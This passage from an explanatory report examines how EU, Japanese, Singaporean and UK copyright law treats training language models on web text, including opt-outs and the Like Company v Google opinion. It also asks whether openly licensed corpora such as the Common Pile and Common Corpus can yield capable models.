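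The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Training a language model fits this definition fairly well, although legislators wrote it before chatbots became popular.

It is harder to say what counts as machine-readable. The directive's preamble gives a website's terms and conditions as an example, but people usually write those for human readers. Courts have given different answers:

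- In September 2024, the regional court in the *LAION* case suggested that a sentence in ordinary language could count if technology existed that could detect it.
- A month later, an Amsterdam court required a technical form such as metadata or tags. That case concerned a news service that reused publishers' feeds, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).
- In December 2025, the Hamburg appeal court held that machines must be able to interpret the reservation, as well as detect it. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* notes that the photographer had not shown that his agency's terms met this standard in 2021.

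Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) described the last of these as the first ruling to examine the requirement in any depth for AI. The date of the crawl may matter as much as the wording of the reservation. Few crawlers in 2021 could recognise "no automated scraping" as a reservation, but the language models that companies now sell can do so easily. A developer that advertises its model's reading comprehension would have trouble arguing that its crawler could not interpret such a sentence, though it could still argue that running a language model over the terms of every website costs too much.

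### *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering its first case on generative AI. It involves Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, including one about Lake Balaton. In July 2023, that portal reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the summary gave the dimensions of a special pool and described local opposition, neither of which was in the article.

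Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. This right is separate from copyright, which the company does not claim in its articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether Google had infringed the press publishers' right by training on the articles and by using them in answers.

In his November opinion, the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, considered the training questions hypothetical because there was no evidence that Gemini had been trained on these articles, and because training is not an online use of them. He still answered the questions and concluded that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, but he warned that some of his answers were provisional (*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar, 2026).

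He accepted robots.txt as a valid way to reserve rights, including the Google-Extended entry that sites use in it to refuse Gemini training. KIberblick reports that website terms might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. If the judges agree with him, a robots.txt file, which an American court treated as only a request, could remove a company's right to train on a site's text in Europe. Such a ruling would also undercut the Munich court's narrower reading of the exception in GEMA's case.

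Szpunar was less favourable to Google on answers that draw on freshly retrieved articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two ways such an answer may infringe the publishers' right. The chatbot may have got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. Although facts are free to use, the answer may also follow the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs to read it. Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not meet this test, but he rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to such use by leaving their articles open to everyone.

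The judges have not set a date for their ruling. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's economics for assuming that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. The same doubt applies to opting out, because a news site that would lose a large share of its readers by refusing may reluctantly leave its pages open.

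### The AI Act's copyright duties

An owner who has opted out still has to find out whether a developer complied. The EU's AI Act helps a little with this. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Both duties apply to open-source developers too.

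The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the largest web sources. A large company has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, measured by the amount of text. A newspaper could probably learn from this list that a company had scraped it, but a small blog would usually not be on it, and neither could tell which pages the company used.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duties. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, not to evade paywalls, to keep known piracy sites out of their crawls, to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to handle complaints from owners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does so in another way.

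Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office checks whether a company has a policy and a summary, but does not examine individual works. An owner who thinks a developer ignored her reservation therefore has to sue in a national court, with only the summary as evidence.

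The Commission has also consulted on which opt-out methods developers should have to recognise. The law firm Garrigues sees this as an attempt to fill a gap, since the *LAION* ruling raised the technical standard without creating a common one. In *Copyright & AI*, a commentary from a technology industry group's policy site, Wham (2026) argues that mandating particular methods would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and prefers international standards. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) also wants standard signals, and argues that owners would keep their rights over infringing outputs even under a rule with no opt-out. But those rights are of little use to an owner whose text improved a model without appearing in its outputs.

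### Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work in any way necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example and applies equally to companies and universities. Its reasoning resembles Sag's theory of non-expressive use, but Japan's legislators put it into the statute.

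The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner. In its 2024 guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. It also thought the exception would not cover training meant to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works. An owner's objection alone does not defeat the exception, but the exception may not apply if the developer evades a technical block that suggests the owner plans to sell the material as a dataset.

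Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies. The Act defines this to include using works as examples to improve a computer program, and gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. The developer must have lawful access to the works, so it can't get around a paywall to copy them. It may share the copies only to verify results or for joint research, so it can't publish the corpus. Contract terms that exclude the exception are void, so a ban on training in a website's terms is much weaker than in the United States.

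The United Kingdom has no text and data mining exception for commercial training. In December 2024, the government proposed one like Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, with an opt-out, but musicians, writers and other creators objected strongly. Parliament then required a report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the law unchanged. The British restriction on training covers only copying in Britain, so a company can train in another country instead. This limit mattered when Getty sued Stability AI, because Getty had no evidence that the model had been trained in Britain.

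The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its rules by training models elsewhere. The AI Act's preamble states that anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU should respect reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, wherever the training took place. But a preamble cannot create a duty by itself, and a country's copyright law normally covers only acts within its borders.

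### One web page in six places

Suppose an instrument maker publishes a page on accordion repair under a CC BY-NC-SA licence. Anyone can read it, and the site has no robots.txt rule. A company copies the page to train a paid chatbot that never reproduces any of it.

A non-commercial licence does not permit a company to use the text commercially, so the company needs a copyright exception. An owner in Europe might argue that choosing such a licence also reserves her rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive. Creative Commons said in 2021 that its licences should not be read that way, so she would be safer adding an opt-out to her site's robots.txt file.

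| Where the company trains | Can it use the page? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if training is fair use | A court's view of the purpose and market harm; a robots.txt rule would make little difference |
| Canada | Only if fair dealing covers training, which is undecided | The Ontario suits, or terms that the company accepted |
| European Union | Probably, under Article 4 | A machine-readable reservation, or a ruling that rejects Szpunar's view |
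| United Kingdom | No, unless the owner sells it a separate licence | A new exception from Parliament |
| Japan | Yes, under Article 30-4 | Training meant to reproduce the page's expression, or unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Yes, under the data-analysis exception | Evading a paywall, or sharing the copies |

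## Can a capable model be trained on permitted text alone?

A British company that wants to train a commercial model in the UK without buying licences can use only text it already has permission to use. How good such a model can be also matters to fair use in the United States, because under *Ross* a developer needs a better reason for copying than convenience. Being unable to build the product any other way could be one.

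OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost every kind of expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content* quotes this evidence, which became public in January 2024.

The claim that a capable model needs copyrighted text is easy to accept if read literally, because copyright covers even text that its writers let anyone use, such as Wikipedia. For fair use, it matters more whether developers need text that nobody has licensed to them.

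Later versions of the argument are softer or put more weight on cost. In its response to the British government's copyright consultation, OpenAI asked for a policy that recognises "the crucial role of data". In the 2026 New York litigation, Sag and the Justice Department stressed the difficulty and cost of licensing.

Proof that a capable model can be trained on permitted text alone would weaken a developer's justification for copying novels, but on another fair-use factor it would also weaken the novelists' claim that the copying harmed their market.

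### What went into the Common Pile

The Pile, the dataset that included Books3, has a successor without unlicensed books. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's 2025 release announcement for the new dataset, describes two years of work with universities and companies to collect eight terabytes of text.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset limited to text that is in the public domain or has a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. CC BY, CC BY-SA and permissive software licences qualify. NonCommercial and NoDerivatives licences do not, which rules out MIT's course notes and OpenStax's calculus books.

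They tried to use only sources where the copyright owner had supplied the licence information. Checking this took a lot of manual work:

- For web pages, software searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. The compilers then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where they could confirm that the licence covered all of it.
- For YouTube, where people often upload other people's videos under CC BY, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos.
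- For LibreTexts, they looked for a licence statement in each section of each book.
- They left out OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, because it was known to give wrong licences.

They took the full text of about 320,000 openly licensed papers from arXiv. They could also take the abstracts of all 2.5 million arXiv papers, because arXiv releases its metadata under CC0.

Filtering for quality, language and duplicates cut the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. The table shows the main kinds of text that remained and how much each contributed to the mix Kandpal and colleagues trained on. They repeated the sources they thought were best and used only a quarter of the patents.

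| Kind of text | Size after filtering | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 661 GB | 4% |
| Research papers and abstracts | 351 GB | 34% |
| Computer code | 260 GB | 13% |
| Books out of copyright | 137 GB | 2% |
| Forums and chat logs | 135 GB | 20% |
| Government and legal documents | 128 GB | 4% |
| Wikis | 71 GB | 10% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 58 GB | 9% |
| Open-access scholarly books | 12 GB | 2% |
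| Open textbooks and teaching materials | 4 GB | 0.6% |
| News | 0.3 GB | 0.04% |

The news comes from 20 outlets, including Global Voices and Iran's Tasnim News Agency but no major American or British newspaper. The books include hardly any recent novels, because most are either scholarly or nearly a century old.

### How the Comma models did

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared them with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens, but not only on licensed text. The table gives some of the scores as percentages, along with those of Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on far more text.

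| Test | Llama 1 (1T tokens) | Comma (1T) | Llama 2 (2T) | Comma (2T) | Qwen3 (36T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how an everyday scene continues | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval: short programs, ten attempts each | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
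| Average without the two programming tests | 59.9 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 |

Comma's lead over the two Llama models comes from the programming tests, and open licences are unusually common for code. Without those tests, it trails them by 1.0 and 1.5 points. That gap is small enough to show that a developer could have built, without any unlicensed text, a model about as good as the small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and offered for commercial use.

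The rival models came from different teams and were up to two years older, which weakens the comparison. In a fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical smaller models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, the filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7 across seven tests, compared with 40.8 for the Common Pile mix, 39.6 for the original Pile, and between 36.2 and 37.6 for three earlier openly licensed corpora.

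All the main corpora have enough text for training on 28 billion tokens, so FineWeb's lead must come from the kind of text it contains. FineWeb and the Common Pile were about equal on exam and science questions, but FineWeb was far ahead on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking that test to text about hobbies and sports, personal blogs and tutorials, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

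This result helps developers more with some copyright owners than with others. The model's weaker scores on these tests seem to come from the lack of blogs, and thousands of hobby bloggers are much harder to license from than a few textbook publishers. But none of the tests measures how well a model writes a short story or explains calculus to a struggling student, and recent novels and textbooks might matter more for those tasks.

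### Common Corpus and the 2026 successors

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens. Most of it is in the public domain, including old newspapers and books from European libraries, and nine languages have at least ten billion tokens each.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on their corpus of permitted text, the larger with 1.2 billion weights. On a test of grammar in many languages, the larger model got 79.7%, almost the same as Google's similar-sized Gemma 3. On a test of choosing between two endings to a story, it got 52.6% and Gemma got 59.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model had learned little of what that test measures. The researchers accept that the corpus alone is large enough only for small models.

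Projects in 2026 have built on these collections. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copyright risk in models' outputs, introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained only on the Common Pile. TinyComma did better than other open models of its size on the project's tests. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) released 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training corpus contained. The project combined these with about 487 billion tokens of English, code, German and Danish from existing collections, so it increased the supply of Dutch text much more than the total supply.

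### Is the text in open corpora really permitted?

Even careful compilers will include some text by mistake, such as a page from a copyrighted book quoted in a public-domain federal report. Compilers also differ in how much risk they accept. Common Corpus draws on OpenAlex and a collection of YouTube transcripts, both of which Kandpal and colleagues rejected.

Stack Exchange and Wikimedia's sites, whose text carries ShareAlike licences, make up 22% of Comma's training mix. A developer who publishes a model trained on that mix faces the unsettled question of whether the ShareAlike terms apply to its weights. One way to avoid the question is to leave such text out, as KL3M, an earlier corpus, did. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents, and it had the lowest score of any corpus in the 28-billion-token test.

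*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) takes the same strict view on a smaller scale. Only 1,431 of its 2,657 training articles had a licence that its author considered permissive. The author published a model fine-tuned on those articles alone but kept the one trained on all 2,657 private, describing the release of such weights under an open licence as "legally unsettled".

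Attributing a chatbot's output is much harder than attributing the documents in a corpus. The filtered Common Pile has 234 million documents, and Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output to the documents that influenced it is still a research problem.

Text written by other models is a further difficulty, because a developer could have a model trained on unlicensed books write a million textbook pages and then call those pages open. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text because nobody has established whether a developer may license it freely. Common Corpus is less strict. Its compilers corrected scanning errors with a tool based on Meta's Llama 3. The tool sometimes rewrites badly damaged passages, and although it probably adds little of anyone else's expression, the corpus depends slightly on a model trained on unlicensed text.

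Machine-written text can have a misleading label too. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained on a Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers from Stanford. The translation is labelled GPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use, but Stanford released the original under CC BY-NC, which does not. The model's developers chose Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, for the model.

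### Apertus and permission by silence

Apertus, a Swiss model, is much larger than any of these, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers could find that much text because they defined permission more loosely. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that they excluded sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that Common Crawl had saved years before the block. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest.

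If a site had no robots.txt file, the developers treated its text as usable, so text by a hobbyist who has never heard of robots.txt stays in the corpus. This approach resembles the European rule in Article 4, but in the United States the developers would still need to rely on fair use for most of the text.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It was weaker on factual knowledge, scoring 65.2% on MMLU to Llama's 75.9%.

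The opt-outs are probably not the main reason. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, with and without the sites that had opted out. The average score on general tests was 42.5% with those sites, 42.8% without them, and 42.6% after also removing 1,158 news publishers. Performance did fall in medical knowledge, where a few large publishers supply much of the best text.

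News may have made so little difference partly because other sites republish it. In the same experiment, removing the opted-out sites only reduced the share of documents with a long passage matching *The New York Times* from 0.354% to 0.267%. A developer can therefore honour a newspaper's opt-out and still train on copies of its articles, some of which may have been republished without permission.

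The Swiss supercomputing centre where Apertus was trained announced version 1.5 of the model on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the developers trained the smaller of the earlier models on another four trillion tokens and the larger on another two trillion. In September 2026, Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* judged that Apertus was closing the gap with its rivals but still had weaknesses on key tasks.

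### How far the open supply would stretch

At about four bytes per token, the filtered Common Pile has roughly 460 billion distinct tokens. Adding Common Corpus brings the total to about 2.5 trillion, which is an overestimate because both include Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and some of the same code. The table shows how many times a developer would have to go through the combined text to match the token counts of some recent training runs.

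| Training run | Tokens | Passes over both open corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 2.4 |
| Apertus, first version | 15 trillion | 6 |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 20.7 trillion | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 15 |

Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text, but that the benefit of further passes eventually fell to nothing. Four passes over both corpora would give about ten trillion tokens, which is more than Olmo 3 used but half of JoyAI-LLM Flash's total and just over a quarter of Qwen3's.

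The Comma models already relied heavily on repetition. The one-trillion-token run had only about 315 billion distinct tokens, so each appeared about three times on average. For the two-trillion-token run, Kandpal and colleagues repeated the same mix, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. They think a mix designed for the longer run would have done better.

The supply of permitted text is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from after 2019. Licensing deals can add to it, especially for news and textbooks. But an open licence doesn't oblige anyone to make copying easy. Stack Exchange stopped uploading its full archive to the Internet Archive in 2024, so the Common Pile's compilers had to rely partly on volunteers' copies.

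### The untested frontier

The largest model these projects trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text has seven billion weights. Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size, scored 14 points higher on average than the better Comma model. But Qwen3 8B was trained on 18 times as many tokens, with a different mix of text and newer methods, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the restriction to open text.

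Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Fan and colleagues found that opt-outs caused almost no loss of general performance at 1.5 billion weights, but a larger model can retain more rare facts and might lose more when a specialist source is excluded. These studies mostly test models on multiple-choice questions and short programs, which are weak evidence of performance on the long research and software tasks people give the leading models in 2026.

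A useful model can be built from permitted text alone, but OpenAI's claim about "leading" models remains untested. In an American court, the lack of a test should count against a developer to the extent that its defence rests on necessity, because the developer has to prove fair use. The developer also has the corpus and computing power to test the claim, which most copyright owners do not.
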